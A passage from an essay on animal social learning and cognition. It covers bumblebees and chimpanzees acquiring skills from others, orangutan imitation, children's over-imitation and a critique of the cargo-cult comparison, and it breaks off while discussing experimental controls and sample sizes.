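The coiled string tested this. Because the string lay in a zigzag under the table, the first tugs did not bring the flower closer. A bee that had learned from the demonstration that pulling gets the flower should have kept pulling, but none of the 27 got the flower. Alem and colleagues concluded that observers learned the pulling itself by trial and error, with the approaching flower as the reward for each tug. Taylor and colleagues had explained crows' string pulling in much the same way. However, some bees may instead have failed because the coiled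 string was harder to find and grip, since only half a centimetre stuck out, compared with 2.5 centimetres in the step-by-step training.

It is less clear what drew the bees to the right spot. When the string was where they had seen it, 92 per cent flew straight to that side of the table. When the researchers moved it, only 28.5 per cent went first to the side where the other bee had been, barely more than the 25 per cent expected by chance. These first flights fit better with bees looking for the string and the place together than with Alem and colleagues' view that the place was the main attraction and the string a lesser one. A bee attracted by the place alone should have gone back there even when the string had moved.

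The ghost display suggests that bees need to see another bee, although the researchers could not film the observers in the chamber and so don't know whether those bees ever looked at the moving flower.

### From one bee to a colony

Alem and colleagues then put one trained bee into each of three colonies and let the foragers into the arena two at a time, in the order they arrived. After 150 paired visits per colony, 54 of the 104 foragers had learned to pull strings. In three other colonies without a trained bee, none of the 166 foragers did.

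The videos show how the bees learned to pull the string. At first a newcomer flew about the arena and paid little attention to its companion. Then it landed beside the companion, which had just pulled out a flower, and drank from the flower too. After one or more free meals, it began following its companion round the table and pressing up against it while the companion pulled. It touched the string, then tugged at it, and got sugar because its companion was also pulling. Finally it pulled a flower out by itself. On average, a bee had seen about five successful pulls before it did this.

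This closely resembles Miller and Dollard's example of the younger brother. The newcomer gets sugar by staying near a bee that knows what to do, so the other bee becomes a cue for sugar. Staying near it puts the newcomer's legs on the string when the flower is about to come out. The newcomer does not need to copy a movement or know why strings matter.

In one colony the trained bee died after 58 visits, but the skill kept spreading. In two colonies it passed along a chain of up to four sets of learners. A skill that almost no bee discovers can therefore become common in a colony through reward and attraction to other bees. This greatly weakens the argument that animals with a tradition must be able to imitate. Other traditions may work differently, and the string task is easy to pass on because each useful tug produces a visible result.

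### A box with a step that earns nothing

A harder task removes that feature. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and her team used a box with a clear lid that turned when a bee pushed a red tab, uncovering the sugar. A blue tab blocked the red one. The bee first had to push the blue tab out of the way, which meant moving away from sugar it could see, and it got no reward for that step.

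No bee opened the box alone, although two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third colony for 24 days. The bees fully opened a blue tab only once, and did not go on to open the box. Bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so the trials lasted longer than a typical bee's foraging life. Even the bees that were to serve as models did not learn to open the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. The researchers had to remove this reward gradually because the bees tended to give up.

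The researchers then paired each of 15 untrained bees with a trained one for 30 to 40 sessions. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although they had never been rewarded for pushing the blue tab. Only two of them opened it often enough to count as proficient.

The researchers explain this learning by association. Some of the trained bees pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs in a single movement. All five successful learners had been with trained bees that squeezed through. Squeezing almost merges the two steps, so the sugar comes soon after the first push. A learner following close behind would also squeeze through and reach the sugar, reproducing the other bee's movements without imitating them. Successful learners spent longer following than unsuccessful ones, about 19 minutes against 10, though the difference was not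 quite statistically significant.

The evidence that squeezing helped is weaker than it looks. Ten learners were paired with squeezers and five with non-squeezers, and all five learners that succeeded were paired with squeezers. If the technique made no difference, that would still happen about 8 per cent of the time. Colony may also have mattered. Four of the five bees paired with non-squeezers came from the same colony, and the two bees from that colony paired with squeezers failed as well, so that colony may just have been slow to learn.

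The main result doesn't depend on this. Through simple social learning, bees can apparently acquire a skill that they do not discover individually, which some researchers had thought only humans could do. Bridges and her team accept that one bee in a million might solve the box alone. But the result extends the operant account as much as it challenges it, because chance and reward could not get a lone bee past an unrewarded step, and following a companion made a bee less dependent on chance.

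### What 66 chimpanzees did not invent

Researchers have been asking the same question about chimpanzees for longer. Claudio Tennie and others argue that apes acquire only techniques they could have invented alone, and they call this set of techniques the species' zone of latent solutions. On this view, seeing others use a tool makes an ape more likely to try, but each ape reinvents the technique for itself. Humans, by contrast, copy know-how, so each generation can build on things that none of its members could have invented.

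*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get a few peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer go back. For three months the boxes stood in the enclosures with about 75 balls around each one, and no chimpanzee worked the drawer successfully. Both groups clearly wanted the peanuts, since they broke off the lid and took some. The boxes stayed for another eight months under looser supervision, and nobody found a ball inside.

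The researchers then trained one female from each group in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch. Over the next two months 14 chimpanzees learned the skill. One of them, Rachel, had seen only nine successes, and none had seen fewer. Another chimpanzee, Renate, was close by for 406 successes but never learned.

To find out whether watching was responsible, the researchers analysed the order in which the chimpanzees learned and who had watched whom, which is the kind of record that Galef's argument about potato washing needed. In their model, a chimpanzee's rate of learning, compared with that of a similar one that has seen nothing, is

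1 + *s* × *n*

where *n* is the number of successes it has seen and *s* is the effect of each one. The lowest plausible value of *s* was 0.461, so a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast. This is a substantial effect. But the range of uncertainty was very wide. When the researchers converted it into the share of learning that was due to watching others, they got anything from 18.5 to 100 per cent.

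The setup had also changed since the first three months, with the box now hanging on the mesh of the chimpanzees' indoor quarters and a person supplying the peanuts by hand. A third group with the new setup but no trained chimpanzee would have shown whether these changes mattered. The researchers had also lost recordings of hundreds of first-phase attempts in a theft, although the absence of balls in the boxes makes this loss less serious.

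It is also uncertain what the 14 chimpanzees learned from their models. Attraction to the box can't be the whole explanation, because the groups had been handling it for months. But a chimpanzee might have learned only that balls go into the drawer, and then worked out the movements alone. The box had only one solution, so there was no two-action test. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that the chimpanzees copied know-how, but leave later experiments to rule out simpler kinds of social learning. The primatologist Frans de Waal told Scientific American he hoped the long debate "is now over", while Van Leeuwen cautions in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate* that "it is only one study".

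### Nuts, naive apes and borrowed tools

An animal's failure to invent something is informative only if it had a fair chance. Kathelijne Koops and her team gave wild chimpanzees from a community that does not crack nuts everything they needed to crack them. Over more than a year, about 20 animals made about 100 visits, and none cracked a nut. The team concluded that chimpanzees must learn nut-cracking from others. Tennie and Call (2024), in *Refocusing the Debate*, object that these chimpanzees plainly did not want the nuts. They had also argued that chimpanzees may learn nut-cracking only when young, so the test needs animals of the right age. Koops, Biro and colleagues (2023) defend the experiment in *Appropriate knowledge of wild chimpanzee behavior (‘know-what’) and field experimental protocols (‘know-how’)*. But about five visits per animal is not many, and an animal that doesn't want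 the food has no reason to work for it. Call also co-wrote the vending-machine study, in which the broken lids at least show that the animals were motivated.

When researchers gave four captive orangutans nuts and wooden hammers without showing them what to do, the adults opened nuts with their teeth, but one juvenile began cracking them with a hammer. Wild orangutans are not known to crack nuts. One success is enough to show that an ape can find the technique without a model, but one young orangutan can't show how wild chimpanzees usually learn it. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* (Bandini and Tennie, 2020) lists many other cases of tool use that appeared without a known model. They include indirect evidence of nut-cracking by chimpanzees in Cameroon, which suggests that chimpanzees have invented it more than once.

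Wild chimpanzees can also get a working tool from an animal that knows how to use it, which most of these experiments leave out. Hernandez-Aguilar (2026) reports on camera-trap footage from Dindefelo in Senegal, where chimpanzees use tools to fish for algae and termites and to dip for ants. In nearly 15 hours of footage recorded between 2017 and 2025, 33 tools passed from one chimpanzee to another, mostly between mothers and their offspring. In most cases the young animal picked up a tool that the other had abandoned, or took one without resistance.

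The analysis compared the 30 seconds before and after each transfer, leaving out abandoned tools. After a transfer, givers spent less time using tools, while receivers used tools more and got more mouthfuls of food. Hernandez-Aguilar counts this as a form of teaching, because the giver loses something and the receiver benefits. The loss is not surprising, since an animal that has just given up its tool will use tools less for a while. The gain is more interesting from an operant point of view, because a young chimpanzee with a suitable stick, at a place where the stick works, can be rewarded for its first clumsy attempts without first having to choose or make a tool. To show that this speeds up learning, researchers would need to follow young chimpanzees for years and check whether those that receive more tools become skilled sooner.

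## Copying that achieves nothing, and the comparison with cargo cults

A young chimpanzee that takes its mother's stick can soon use it to get food, but other acts of copying bring no obvious benefit. In a well-known example, an orangutan named Supinah tried to make a fire. She was an adult female at Camp Leakey in Indonesian Borneo, where the primatologist Biruté Galdikas prepared formerly captive orangutans for life in the forest. The orangutans roamed freely and could watch the staff cook, wash clothes, saw wood and weed the paths.

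Russon and Galdikas described what these orangutans copied in *Imitation in free-ranging rehabilitant orangutans* (1993). In *Learning by imitation*, Byrne and Russon (1998) went through Supinah's fire-making step by step. She had the embers of a cooking fire, a can of kerosene, a plastic cup, a lid and some sticks. Over about 20 minutes she blew on the glowing tip of a stick, dipped a hot stick into a cup of kerosene, changed the kerosene and dipped the stick again. She also touched a soaked stick to a hot one, fanned a soaked stick with the lid and poured kerosene on the embers, but never got a fire going.

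Supinah used the same materials as the camp's cooks, and fanned with the same lid and the same movement. Byrne and Russon thought that any of her techniques could have worked if done skilfully. They counted four ingredients (heat, air, wood and kerosene), of which she combined up to three but never all four. They suggested that three might be the most an ape can keep in mind at once. She may also not have known what each ingredient was for. She twice dipped a glowing stick into a cup of kerosene, which can easily put the stick out.

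### Imitation or tinkering?

Russon and Galdikas observed free-ranging orangutans without a control group, so they had to judge each possible case of imitation by how well other explanations fitted it. Of 354 such cases, they picked out 54 complex ones that they thought associative learning could not easily explain. The most persuasive were long, unusual acts that matched a procedure people used in the camp and that an orangutan was unlikely to discover alone.

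In one such case, an orangutan called Siswoyo followed a member of staff who was weeding a path with a hoe. Unlike his colleagues, he piled the cuttings in a row behind him. Siswoyo chopped at the weeds with a stick, pulled some out by hand, and left her own ragged row of cuttings down the middle of the path. Interest in the weeds might explain why she pulled them up, but not why she left the cuttings in a row.

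Social enhancement could account for part of Supinah's behaviour too. If watching the cooks drew her to the cup, the can and the embers, she might have poured and dipped while exploring them. The orangutans at the camp poured water, sand and kerosene into all sorts of containers. The fanning is the best evidence against this explanation, because she used a particular object in a particular way.

In a commentary on Byrne and Russon's article, Mark Chen and three colleagues suggested that seeing an activity might activate actions the animal already knows, which it then combines without any higher reasoning. They cited Epstein's pigeons, which had put together pushing and climbing to reach a toy banana. This might explain how Supinah assembled her performance, but she would still have had to learn the individual actions somewhere.

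Jorion (1998), in *A methodological behaviourist model for imitation*, proposed that Supinah was seeking a reward, the laughter of the people watching, so her failure to light the stick was part of a successful strategy. Apes that live among people may well learn that copying them gets a reaction. But Jorion inferred the laughter from the outcome, and Byrne and Russon's account of the incident doesn't mention any. Supporting this explanation would require a record of how people reacted and whether she performed more when they did. Even then, laughter could explain why she kept copying the cooks but not how she matched their movements.

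Patricia Bauer, a developmental psychologist, argued that the pointlessness of such acts made them better evidence of imitation. An animal that wants a result may work out how to get it by itself, and if the materials allow only one good method, this can look like imitation. An orangutan presumably doesn't care whether a path has weeds on it, so it has little reason to start weeding by itself. This seems right to me about weeding, but it is less clear for fire, which might interest an orangutan for its own sake.

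### Grass in the ear

In 2010 a chimpanzee called Julie, at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia, began putting a blade of grass in her ear and leaving it there. Seven others in her group took up the habit, including her son Jewel, and it continued after her death. In *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics*, van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues (2025) reported that the habit had also spread in a group of eight that had no contact with Julie's.

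This time the researchers first saw grass in the ear of a male called Juma, on 16 August 2023. Four more chimpanzees did the same within a week. On 27 August Juma left a piece of grass hanging from his rectum, and another male, Commando, did so the same day. Three more followed four days later, and another in October. Of three chimpanzees that joined the group that December, one was wearing grass in her ear by April. In about 1,100 hours of observation, the researchers saw none of the 136 chimpanzees in the sanctuary's other groups wear grass in the rectum, and only two wear it in the ear, Jewel and another member of Julie's old group.

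Van Leeuwen and colleagues compared statistical models with and without social learning to assess whether each animal had invented the habit for itself. The model with social learning received 99 per cent of the support for both habits. However, it treated any two chimpanzees in the same group as connected, regardless of who had watched whom. The result therefore shows little more than that the new cases were concentrated in one group.

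That concentration is certainly not a coincidence. Suppose five of the sanctuary's 144 chimpanzees had taken up the ear habit independently, with each equally likely to do so. The probability that the four after Juma would all come from his group is

7/143 × 6/142 × 5/141 × 4/140

or about one in 477,000. But the calculation can't distinguish copying from a cause that affected the whole group, such as an itch. The researchers and the veterinary staff saw no inflamed skin, diarrhoea or unusual scratching, which makes a medical cause less likely.

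The chimpanzees may have first copied the habit of putting grass in their ears from people. Live Science's *Chimps develop fashion trend by shoving grass in their ears* reports that the two groups shared keepers, some of whom cleaned their own ears with grass or matchsticks. This would explain why the same habit appeared twice at one sanctuary. If several chimpanzees copied a keeper directly, the statistical model would still have counted them as learning from one another. The keepers are a much less likely source for the second habit.

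Wild chimpanzees also copy techniques they do not need. Hobaiter and Byrne (2010), in *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual*, describe Tinka, a male in Uganda with almost completely paralysed hands. He scratched his back by holding a hanging vine taut and rubbing against it. Seven healthy young chimpanzees used the same technique, and its distribution matched how much their ranges overlapped with his and how much time they spent near him. These chimpanzees could have scratched themselves by hand, but rubbing against a vine presumably still relieved an itch, so the copying was rewarded.

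### The step that children keep

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) tested more directly whether chimpanzees copy useless acts. They showed young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary how to get food from a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, then put it through an opening at the front and drew out the food. A partition inside the box kept the stick from reaching the food from the top. With an opaque box, the chimpanzees usually copied both steps. With a transparent box, which revealed the partition, they mostly skipped the first step.

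Children aged three and four kept poking the stick into the top of both boxes. Psychologists call this over-imitation, which means copying steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result.

The chimpanzees' choice suggests that they used what they could see of the mechanism. They may not have needed to understand much, since a clear view of where the front opening led could have drawn them to it even if they didn't know what the partition did. Chimpanzees also sometimes copy an odd method. According to the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, chimpanzees that saw a person turn on a light in an unusual way, such as with the head, copied the method only if the person's hands had been free. When the person's hands were full, there was an obvious reason for the odd method.

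In one of several possible explanations for children's over-imitation, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) argued that children take an adult's deliberate actions as information about how an object works. They first trained children to point out silly, unnecessary steps, then told them to leave such steps out. The children still copied unnecessary actions on a box, even when they thought the experiment was over and were in a hurry. But they rarely copied a useless action on an object that didn't touch the box, as one would expect if they were trying to work out how the box worked.

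Other researchers think that children copy the extra step because they believe that is how the task is supposed to be done. Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy (2013) found that children protested when a puppet left out the useless step, especially if the adult had presented the whole sequence as a kind of game. Children may also copy to get on with the person they are watching. These explanations can all be true of different children or situations, but they lead to different predictions. For example, children should copy less when the person is absent if they are copying to please that person, but not if they have misunderstood the box.

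Reward could help keep the useless step going once a child has copied it, because the child gets the prize every time. This would be reinforced mimicry. But the chimpanzees with the transparent box also saw food follow the useless step, and they dropped it, so reward alone can't explain the difference.

Over-imitation may also be sensible in the long run. People depend on many procedures whose workings they can't see, such as soaking and cooking certain roots to make them safe to eat. A learner who leaves out every step with no obvious purpose will sometimes leave out one that matters. If unnecessary steps take little effort, copying all of them can be worthwhile for the same reason that an animal can benefit from hiding at every rustle in the grass.

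### Copying a recipe

Richard Byrne has proposed how an animal could copy something more useful than a single movement without understanding why it works. He distinguishes the details of an action from the structure of the whole skill, which includes its stages, their order, how the two hands work together, and which parts to repeat. Byrne and Russon call copying this structure "program level" imitation. The learner works out the details by trial and error.

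The main example is how mountain gorillas eat stinging nettles. A gorilla strips the leaves upwards off a stem with one hand, repeats this until it has a good handful, and twists off the leaf stalks with the other hand. It then picks out any debris and folds the leaves over its thumb, so that most of the stings are inside the parcel it puts in its mouth.

A young gorilla sees its mother do this thousands of times. Her exact movements vary, but every successful attempt passes through the same stages, such as a bundle of stripped leaves and then a bundle without stalks. Byrne argued in *Imitation as behaviour parsing* (2003) that an observer could find the structure of a skill by picking out these regularities, without knowing what the stages were for. The young gorilla might learn from its mother that folding comes after stripping, and learn how best to fold from being stung.

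The similarities and differences among the gorillas fit this proposal. The animals differed in their grips and small movements, but the overall organisation was essentially the same in all of them. A young gorilla's preferred hand matched its mother's or the dominant male's no more often than expected by chance. Byrne and Russon thought that trial and error was unlikely to produce such a uniform organisation, because six to ten stages can be arranged in so many ways. Even six stages can be arranged in 720 orders.

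However, most of those orders are impossible, since a gorilla can't fold leaves it hasn't picked. Bauer argued that similar hands, the same plant and the same need to avoid stings might lead every gorilla to the same solution. She estimated that an infant has nearly 11,000 hours near a feeding mother before weaning, which also leaves plenty of time for it to learn by itself. Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and two colleagues later found that captive gorillas handled nettles in broadly the same way, even though they had no wild gorillas to copy. This considerably weakens the argument that wild gorillas must copy the technique, although it doesn't show that they never do.

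Byrne's idea may still describe some of what the orangutans did. Siswoyo reproduced the sequence of clearing a stretch, piling the cuttings and moving on, but used a stick where the man had used a hoe. Supinah seems to have copied parts of the procedure for making a fire without getting the whole arrangement right. She could have got it right and made a fire without understanding it any better.

### Cargo cults

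In a 1974 speech to graduates at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman described people who copy a procedure but miss what makes it work. He said that islanders in the South Seas had seen aircraft bring goods during the Second World War and wanted the planes to return. They laid out runways, lit fires along them, and sat a man in a hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no planes landed. He used the term "cargo cult science" for research that looked like science but was done by people who lacked the honesty to look for everything that might be wrong with a result.

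Feynman compared scientists, not animals, to cargo cults, although one of his examples was an experiment with rats. A researcher he called Young wanted rats in a long corridor to choose the third door from wherever they started, but they kept going to the door where the food had been before. Young changed the doors' appearance, the smells and the lighting, but this did not stop them. He finally discovered that the rats could tell where they were by the sound of the floor, and he prevented this by laying the corridor on sand. Feynman complained that later researchers ran rats through mazes without taking such precautions.

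Anthropologists have recorded much more variety than the story about runways suggests. "Cargo cult" is a loose name for movements in Melanesia, the islands from New Guinea to Fiji, whose followers expected a great change in their lives, often including the arrival of manufactured goods. Some began long before the Second World War. In 1919, people around the Gulf of Papua expected a steamship to bring their dead relatives and a cargo of goods. The government anthropologist F. E. Williams described followers shaking in trances and sitting in European clothes at tables decorated with flowers.

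Accounts of imitation airstrips have some basis in fact. In 1943, on Tanna, in what is now Vanuatu, followers of a figure called John Frum cleared an airstrip for American planes. But the movement had begun before American troops arrived. Its followers had left the missions' churches and returned to customs that the missionaries had suppressed, so waiting for aircraft was only one part of it.

Many anthropologists now avoid the term "cargo cult" or use it only with reservations. In *Cargo Cult* (1993), Lamont Lindstrom traced it to a 1945 magazine article in which a settler blamed unrest on religious teaching about equality. Colonial officials used such labels to treat political opposition as irrational. Nancy McDowell (1988) argued that cargo cults were not a distinct kind of thing, and that the label separated them from the other ways Melanesians thought about change. In *The Trumpet Shall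 Sound* (1957), Peter Worsley had already interpreted many of the movements as resistance to colonial rule.

### How well the comparison fits

In the popular story of cargo cults, someone copies the form of an activity, the copy lacks whatever made the original work, and no reward follows. These features also seem to appear in animal behaviour, but few of the cases have all three.

| Case | Form copied | Cause missing | Reward absent |
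|---|---|---|---|
| Runways in Feynman's story | Yes | Yes | No planes came |
| Supinah's fire-making | In part | Yes | No fire, but perhaps attention or enjoyment |
| Grass in the ear | Probably | No known result to produce | No visible reward |
| Children with the transparent box | Yes | Only for the extra step | No, they got the prize |

Supinah comes closest to a cargo cult, but the comparison assumes that she wanted a fire. Byrne and Russon inferred that she did because her techniques could have produced one. If she was playing, or enjoyed handling the cup and the lid, then she had not failed at anything. The grass-wearing chimpanzees fit less well, because nobody knows of any result that they were trying and failing to get. Skinner's pigeons, which repeated useless movements while food arrived on a timer, lack the first feature, copying, because each bird was alone.

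An unrewarded act should eventually undergo extinction, so a habit that lasts needs some explanation. Supinah's attempt may not need one, because 20 minutes is too short to show that anything was sustaining it. The grass habits lasted much longer, though not equally in every animal. Most sightings of grass in the rectum were of Juma, and only two members of Julie's old group still wore grass in their ears during the recent observations. Some of the original wearers may have died or moved, but one would expect a gradual decline among the followers if most of them got little out of the habit.

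Occasional coincidence might keep a useless act going. Ships and planes sometimes arrived in Melanesia for reasons unrelated to any ritual, and a believer could take an arrival as a sign that the ritual had worked. Coincidence doesn't explain the chimpanzees' grass behaviour well, because they were not visibly waiting for anything.

Social reward is a more plausible explanation for these fashions. In Utrecht University's *A pointless fashion trend?*, van Leeuwen suggests that copying another chimpanzee may show that one notices and perhaps likes it. Commando, the first to copy Juma's second habit, was an adolescent male who ranked just below him and was at an age when males begin to form alliances. If this explanation is right, chimpanzees that adopt a fashion should get something for it, such as more grooming. Van Leeuwen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

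The act may also be enjoyable in itself, since grass in the ear might tickle. Chimpanzees that get regular meals have spare time, and Durham University's *Chimpanzees adopt social ‘fads’ even when they serve no purpose, study finds* (2025) suggests this may explain why nobody has seen similar fashions in the wild. Young apes sometimes copy actions before they could benefit from them. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes a young chimpanzee that mimed nut-cracking, with no nut or hammer, while watching an older one. If copying or the sensation it produces is rewarding, these acts are rewarded after all, and there is no reason to expect extinction.

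Trust in the demonstrator could sustain copying even when the copier sees no benefit. This is a good explanation for children, who have usually done well by assuming that adults know what they are doing. There is less reason to attribute such trust to the chimpanzees in Horner and Whiten's experiment, which stopped following the demonstrator once they could see inside the box.

The comparison is therefore misleading if it suggests that animals are especially prone to copying actions that achieve nothing, since children did so more than chimpanzees in this experiment. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* notes that apes given a task with objects are more likely to reach the same goal in their own way than to copy the method they saw. The comparison also implies, without evidence, that animals expect the copied action to have some effect. The islanders in Feynman's story had a theory about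 what brought the planes, but nothing suggests that Juma had a theory about what the grass would do.

The comparison with cargo cults misrepresents the people involved by leaving out their reasons. In *Road Belong Cargo* (1964), Peter Lawrence described how people around Madang in New Guinea developed a series of explanations for European wealth and revised them as events proved them wrong. They had seen goods arrive but not the factories that made them, and in their own tradition, successful work depended on ritual knowledge as well as physical skill. They therefore had good reason to suspect that Europeans were keeping such knowledge to themselves. Their position was more like that of the chimpanzees with the opaque box, which copied the useless step when they could not see how the box worked.

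## What the cases share: tests that separate understanding from reward and copying

Horner and Whiten learned much more from making a box transparent than from seeing that their chimpanzees could open it. Most of the other disputes also depended on a similar change to the test, as the table shows.

| Case and claim | Reward history | Most informative control | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
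| Cats reason about latches | Food after each escape | Timing every trial, which revealed relapses | What a calm cat could do with the mechanism in view |
| Pigeons learn useless acts by accident | Food from a timer, whatever they did | A second-by-second record of each bird | Why many birds bobbed at the wall and did not peck |
| Hans the horse calculates | Carrots for stopping at the right tap | Questioners who did not know the answer | Whether a horse could learn to count without cues |
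| Nim the chimpanzee makes sentences | Getting things by signing | Videotape of his teachers as well as of him | Replies that used none of the teacher's recent signs |
| Pigeons reach a banana by insight | Food for pushing and for climbing, taught separately | A second, useless box | Why they pushed towards the banana |
| Bumblebees fetch a ball to reach a flower | Sugar after moving a ball | A flower hidden from the ball's starting point | Whether they would reject an object too low to help |
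| Crows understand rising water | Food for dropping stones | Scoring each drop separately | Why some crows discarded useless objects untried |
| Crows judge weight from movement | Food for choosing heavy or light objects | The same objects with the fan off | Whether they have a general idea of weight |
| Ravens plan for later | Food for using the stone or token | A simulated reward learner | Why waiting affected them more than the simulation |
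| Crows plan for a particular tool | Food for using each of three tools | Two problems that needed different tools | Whether they imagined the future or only remembered the problem |
| Bumblebees pass on string pulling | Sugar beside a skilled companion | Colonies without a trained bee | What drew observers to the string |
| Chimpanzees learn a drawer trick from others | Peanuts | Three months without a model | Which parts of the trick they copied |
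| Chimpanzees copy a fashion for wearing grass | None visible | Other groups at the sanctuary | Why the habit lasted |

A claim also has to be definite enough to test, and claims about insight often aren't. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, notes that psychologists identify insight in people largely by asking about the "aha" feeling. Animals can't report this feeling, so researchers usually look for a sudden solution without trial and error. An animal could meet that standard without experiencing anything like human insight. Shupe suggests studying means-end reasoning instead, which gives a clearer prediction. An animal that knows why an action leads to a result should act differently when the action would no longer work.

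### What happened before the test

Researchers need a record of the animal's life, including what has brought it food, what it has handled and whom it has watched. An animal never rewarded for the necessary acts may still have inherited the habit. Researchers can check this by raising young animals with no adult to copy. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that New Caledonian crows, Hawaiian crows and Galápagos woodpecker finches raised without a tool-using adult still begin to use sticks.

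It is easy to invent a plausible reward history, but without a record, the story shows only what could have happened. For example, the biologist John Alcock suggested that a woodpecker finch carrying a twig for its nest might have poked it into a crevice, dislodged an insect by accident and repeated the act because of the reward. Gavin Hunt and two colleagues objected that nest building has too little to do with foraging for tool use to have evolved this way.

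A record of an animal's experience can also mislead if researchers define the relevant experience too narrowly, for example by ignoring the sugar that bumblebees had already earned by moving a ball. But an animal with very little experience may fail a test because it has never had the chance to learn what the objects can do.

An animal's first attempt is especially useful because it can't reflect anything learned during the test, though it can reflect earlier learning. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* includes a video of Betty, the crow that bent wire, facing her first problem that required three tools in a row. She used the tool on the table to get a medium-length tool, used that to get a long one, and used the long one to get the food. However, this was her fourth trial in the experiment, and she had been getting food with tools for much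 longer.

An animal can also succeed on its first attempt by luck. If four animals guess between two objects, all four will be right one time in 16. Each animal has only one first attempt, so researchers need to test more animals rather than run more trials. A wrong first choice is weak evidence against understanding if the animal has had no chance to see how the apparatus works. Once it has seen how the apparatus works, an animal that understands should need few further tries.

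### Changing the task

In *Fairly flexible*, Russell, Buckley and colleagues (2025) gave monkeys a transfer test with a clear upright tube that had five rods running through it. A piece of cereal rested on one rod and fell within reach once the monkey had pulled out every rod beneath it. At first, four rods were below the cereal and one was above. Once a monkey had learned to leave the top rod alone, the researchers lowered the cereal so that only two rods were below it.

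A monkey pulling rods at random would leave all the upper ones in place on 20 per cent of trials in the first arrangement, but on only 10 per cent in the second, because only one of the ten possible pairs of rods contains both lower ones. The capuchins adjusted to the change much as chimpanzees and gorillas had in an earlier experiment, but only one of five squirrel monkeys was efficient.

The capuchins' success is evidence against a fixed series of movements, but simple rules could also produce it. A monkey that always started with the bottom rod and worked upwards until the cereal fell would succeed every time in both arrangements. So would a monkey that always pulled the rod holding the cereal. Russell and colleagues noted that the apes had not always started with that rod, which counts against the second rule for the apes. A harder test could include a lower rod too short to block the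 cereal, which a monkey working upwards would pull unnecessarily. The researchers could also lay a rod across the top of the cereal to identify a monkey that pulled whatever touched it.

An animal that fails a transfer test may have learned only something narrow, such as a movement or the look of a particular object. But it may also fail because the new apparatus is frightening or hard to understand. Sarah Jacobson and Lydia Hopper suspected that apes had seemed inflexible in earlier experiments partly because the apes couldn't see how the apparatus worked, and they designed the original rod test for this reason.

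### Removing feedback and hidden help

If an animal still acts correctly when it can't see the food getting closer, the sight of the food can't be guiding each movement. Hiding the food is most informative with an animal new to the task, because after hundreds of rewarded trials a habit may continue without visual feedback.

A failure is harder to interpret, because hiding the food can also make an animal clumsy. The type of error is therefore more informative than the drop in performance, as when the string-pulling crows gave up after one correct pull.

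Researchers also have to remove human cues, as Pfungst did with Hans. If an animal succeeds when nobody near it knows the answer, people are probably not cueing it. If the animal fails, it may have depended on cues, or the unfamiliar conditions may have upset it.

But the help can come from the apparatus. Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, describes chickens that played tic-tac-toe in American arcades from the 1970s and seldom lost. Skinner played one several times and lost. A flashing light prompted the chicken to peck a switch, and a computer chose the move. To test whether the chicken understood the game, a researcher would have had to disconnect the computer, because keeping the people nearby ignorant of the best move would have made no difference.

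### Comparing animals that have no model

Researchers also need to compare animals that had a skilled companion with similar animals that had none. If only the first group learns, social learning is the likely explanation, and ghost displays or two-action tests can help show what the animals learned. If both groups learn equally well, the animals did not need a skilled companion under those conditions, though wild animals might still normally learn from one another.

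The comparison can also make a skill look impossible to invent when it is only rare. Suppose each animal has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a trick in any month, and 20 animals have access to the apparatus for three months. The chance that none of them discovers it is

0.99^(20 × 3) ≈ 0.55

This group would fail more often than not. Over ten years, the same 20 animals would almost certainly produce an inventor.

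### A simulated animal

Another useful control is to give the same training to a program that learns only from reward. If the program makes the same choices as the animal, which Lind's simulated ravens mostly did, reward learning is a possible explanation. If it fails, as Q-learning did on the task in which monkeys ranked pictures, that program is too simple, but another reward learner might succeed.

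*The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, describes a way to make the comparison closer. Manuel Baum and colleagues studied cockatoos that had to remove a disc, remove a bar and then open a door to get food from a box. They gave a learning program the same box states and actions as the birds to compare how the birds and the program learned from the same experience.

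This comparison still simplifies the task, since the program removed the disc in a single action while the bird had to coordinate its beak and claws. A program may therefore learn quickly because its designer has already done the difficult part.

Simulations sometimes show that the existing evidence can't distinguish between two explanations. Johanni Brea and colleagues built two models of birds that store food. One replayed past events, while the other linked what, where and when it had stored food to states such as hunger, without replaying anything. Both matched the behaviour of real birds. Scrub-jays hide their food again after another bird has watched them. A simulation by Elske van der Vaart and colleagues suggests that the onlooker might simply cause stress, which makes the jay store and move food more often.

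### Ruling out other reasons for failure

An animal can fail any of these tests because it is frightened, isn't hungry, dislikes the food or can't make the required movement. The task may also conflict with how the animal naturally explores, as the fan test may have done for kea.

To check for such problems, researchers can give the animal a version of the task with the same objects, food and movements but without the difficult step. If the animal fails this version too, its failure in the main test shows little about understanding. That failure is much more informative if the animal does well here and repeatedly fails only when it has to take account of the mechanism. Even then, researchers may have tested only one kind of causal knowledge, since a crow that knows nothing about how water rises may still know that light objects blow about.

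### How many animals are enough?

Epstein's first three fully trained pigeons all reached the banana. This sounds conclusive, but suppose that a proportion *p* of all pigeons would succeed after the same training. The probability that three chosen at random all succeed is *p*³. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the value of *p* that makes this probability 2.5 per cent, which leaves another 2.5 per cent for the other end:

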